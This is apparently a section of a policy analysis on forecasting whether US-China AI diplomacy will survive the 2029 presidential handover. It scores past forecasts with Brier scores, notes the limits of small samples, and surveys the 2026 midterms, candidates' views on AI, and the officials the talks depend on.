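The Brier score, where lower is better, accounts for how confident a forecast was, unlike a count of hits and misses. But it requires probabilities, and few people attached them to their forecasts of AI diplomacy. Online forecasters did so for two of the ten questions.

Traders on the prediction market Manifold bet on whether anyone would announce during 2025 that the AI Safety Institute was closing. At one point after the institute was renamed that June, the market price implied a 48 per cent chance. The question resolved to no, so that forecast has a Brier score of (0.48 − 0)² = 0.2304, barely better than the 0.25 earned by answering 50 per cent to every question.

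The forecasters had difficulty partly because they disagreed about what counted as a shutdown. One user argued that the question should resolve as yes in spirit because the renamed institute was no longer about safety. Another replied that its listed duties, including tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, were mostly unchanged. A moderator settled the matter in January 2026, seven months after the renaming. Questions about the 2029 handover should specify in advance whether a new name counts as a shutdown.

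The other probability is from the forecasting site Metaculus, where eleven people gave a 1 per cent chance that the United States and China would agree on an AI treaty if Washington banned TikTok or forced its sale. The condition was met but no treaty followed, so their forecast scores (0.01 − 0)² = 0.0001. That is nearly perfect, but it provides almost no information about Trump, because a forecaster who knew only that no such treaty had ever existed would have given a similar figure.

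To adjust for easy questions, one can divide a forecaster's score by the score of a continuity forecast on the same question and subtract the result from 1. If both forecasts gave the treaty a 1 per cent chance, the result is zero, meaning that knowledge of the new administration did not improve the forecast.

Nobody can score the longer-range forecasts yet. In late December 2024, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 35 per cent chance that the US and China would sign a treaty to control or monitor AI development before 2030. By July 2025 they gave a 19 per cent chance for 2030 on a similarly worded question, *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024). They may have thought Trump's first six months made a treaty less likely, though different wording or different participants could explain some of the gap. If no treaty is signed, the earlier forecast will score 0.12 and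 the later one 0.04. If one is signed, they will score 0.42 and 0.66. The incident channel doesn't settle either question, since it neither controls nor monitors AI development.

### Why more rows would not help much

The two forecasts give the same answer to two of the ten questions, so only the other eight can separate them. One forecast was right on five of those eight at one deadline and on three at the other. Eight tosses of a fair coin split at least that unevenly 73 per cent of the time, because every result except four to four is at least as uneven. One method would have to win all eight for us to be reasonably sure it was better.

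Even that calculation treats the outcomes as independent, but they are correlated. Statisticians allow for this with an effective sample size, *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), where *n* is the number of outcomes and *ρ* is the average correlation between them. With ten outcomes and an invented correlation of 0.5, the table holds about as much information as 1.8 independent outcomes. Adding questions would hardly help, because at that correlation the effective sample size can never exceed 2. More handovers would help a great deal, and the next is due in January 2029.

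Anyone who writes such a table in 2026 already knows the outcomes, which can influence the choice of questions. Leaving out the New Delhi summit or adding a question about the G20 could seem neutral and still change the score by one hit. There is still time to write the questions for 2029 before the outcomes are known.

### What the 2026 midterms changed

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026. They took seven Senate seats from Republicans to reach at least 54, and the Associated Press estimated that they would finish with about 255 House seats (Mesa 2026, *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*). From January 2027 they can investigate the administration, bargain over spending, pass bills and block nominees (Franzen 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*).

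Democrats are still well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, which is 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate. They also can't make Trump hold a meeting with China. But if Bessent leaves, a Democratic Senate will have to confirm the next Treasury secretary, and senators could ask the nominee to commit to the AI dialogue. Congress could also write CAISI into law, as it did with the State Department's cyber bureau in 2022.

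AI mattered in the campaign mostly because of data centres. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026), which summarises a column by the technology journalist Casey Newton, says that voters in at least 38 places approved bans or restrictions on data centres. It also reports a prediction by Shakeel Hashim of the publication Transformer that Congress will pass a bill on frontier models in early 2027, and that Trump might even sign it. Newton was more cautious, noting that after 2016 Congress spent years debating social media without passing meaningful regulation.

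A frontier-model law would affect diplomacy indirectly. American negotiators could offer to compare binding rules with China, instead of voluntary tests, and a new president could not repeal the law alone. The election may also have made AI diplomacy less stable. Few voters cared about it in 2024, which was a reason to expect continuity, as with UN votes. If voters come to believe that AI takes their jobs or raises their electricity bills, it will look more like trade, where new coalitions change policy more often. So far voters are angry at data centers and companies, and there is little sign that they object to a hotline with Beijing.

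The Congress elected in 2026 will also be replaced on 3 January 2029, seventeen days before the next president's inauguration.

### What the likely candidates have said

Vance has changed his message least. In September 2026, when AI executives warned about their own technology and asked for oversight, he said their requests felt like a "Trojan horse" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Where the candidates stand on AI*). He thinks heavy regulation would give China the advantage and protect big companies from smaller rivals. A forecaster could have found much the same view in his Paris speech, after which the Geneva talks lapsed and the new ones began.

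Secretary of State Marco Rubio has said much more about talking to China in general than about talking to it about AI. In June 2026 he told senators that the two countries had "no choice" but to keep up a dialogue, as Sim (2026) reported in *US and China have ‘no choice’ but to talk despite ‘long-term problems’*. On 10 November he said that conversations about AI had taken place "at a technical level" but were "still a work in progress", with nothing to announce (IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026)). Bessent described the dialogue's aims at length in a speech the same day. Either Rubio was being careful before the Shenzhen summit, or the State Department was not much involved.

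Among Democrats, Kamala Harris has taken the clearest position on China. In Seoul in October she named cyber attacks, AI-enabled weapons and systems escaping human control as existential dangers, and urged the United States to engage China on international rules. "There is room for cooperation where our interests are aligned," she said, according to The Straits Times' *Kamala Harris warns window closing for AI safeguards, urges US-China cooperation* (2026). She has not decided whether to run. Senator Bernie Sanders, whose campaign against rapid AI development has pressured the Democratic contenders, has also proposed working with China on AI safety, Axios reported.

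Other Democratic contenders have talked mainly about domestic rules. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued an order in September on independent auditors and kill switches, and Governor J.B. Pritzker promoted an Illinois bill that requires outside checks on whether companies follow their own safety frameworks. *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers* (Beeton, 2026), an article in a partisan newsletter, reports that Pete Buttigieg, a former transportation secretary, wanted federal regulation like that for aviation or nuclear energy. He had already called the country "dangerously underprepared" in *We Are Still Underreacting on AI* (2025), though he was writing more about work and daily life than about catastrophe.

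Most of these positions are very new. On 23 August 2026, *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI development* (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026) reported that likely candidates were avoiding the question of a pause. On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, publicly warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". By one count that Beeton cites, at least 22 elected politicians, all but three of them Democrats, called for regulation within a day. Ten days after the resignation, Newsom, Harris and Pritzker had all made their positions public. If one resignation can prompt such a response in under two weeks, platforms written in the summer of 2028 may not describe what the same people want in 2029.

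### How good a test 2029 will be

If Harris wins, her stated preferences and Trump's recent practice would both suggest further talks with China. Republicans would also find it awkward to attack her for keeping a channel that Trump agreed to. Continued talks therefore would not show whether preferences or continuity is the better basis for forecasts. US policy toward the UN would be a better test, because Harris's interest in international rules suggests that the United States would return to UN work on AI, while continuity suggests that it would stay away.

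A Vance presidency would be a better test of the China track, because his speeches suggest he would neglect the talks while the administration's record suggests he would continue them. But he would probably rely on much the same supporters as Trump, so even if the talks continued, that would not show they can survive a change of coalition.

Whoever wins, several signs have been more informative than a platform in the cases so far.

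| What to look for | Where it was informative |
|---|---|
| A date for the next AI meeting, fixed before the inauguration | The Geneva talks had none and lapsed; the American and Soviet navies met every year |
| Who takes over trade talks with China | Bessent already ran them when he took on AI |
| What each senior appointee has said about AI risk, counted separately from what they have said about China | Bessent was tough on China and worried about Mythos |
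| Whether a particular model or incident has frightened someone close to the president | The bank repairs of spring 2026 came shortly before the Beijing talks |
| Whether the new team can get what it wants without another government | It could refuse the Paris text alone, but the incident channel needed Xi |
| What keeping an arrangement would cost the new team | Missile launch notices lasted; the ABM Treaty blocked a programme Bush wanted |
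| Reorganisations at State, Commerce or Treasury | Tillerson downgraded the cyber office for unrelated reasons |

Forecasters can check most of these by the spring of 2029, except for a shock like Mythos. Nobody in January 2025 could have known that Mythos was coming, and forecasters in 2029 can only estimate the probability of another such shock.

### What rests on individuals

The AI dialogue with China depends heavily on Bessent, and much of what the public knows about it comes from his speeches and television interviews. The understanding on military AI depends on him even more, since the American account consists of his remarks on CNBC. He has given three versions of that understanding, so a successor who wanted to honour it would first have to find out which one the presidents had agreed to.

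Trump's relationship with Xi also matters to the talks, because the two men set up each stage at or around their own meetings. A new president is unlikely to see Xi three times in the first year. Trade tension could end the meetings before 2029. After the Shenzhen summit, analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) named the new chip curbs, the unfinished tariff deal and politics in Washington as threats to the détente.

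The testing network depends less on particular people, because its members have permanent staff and Britain coordinates it. CAISI's agreements with companies have already outlasted several directors. The September texts on the dialogue and the incident channel are on record in both capitals, but nobody has said publicly who would answer a message. The technical-level conversations Rubio mentioned may be the most useful thing for a new administration to inherit, if career officials conduct them and stay in their posts.

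Xi will probably still be in power in 2029, but He Lifeng may have left office. He Lifeng will be 72, past the usual retirement age, when the Communist Party holds its next congress in 2027, and the vice premiers' current terms end in March 2028. Paulson's successor could deal with a Chinese counterpart who already knew the work. But in his last year, Bessent may have to build a relationship with a new vice premier. If he doesn't, his successor will start with someone who has never discussed AI with an American Treasury secretary.
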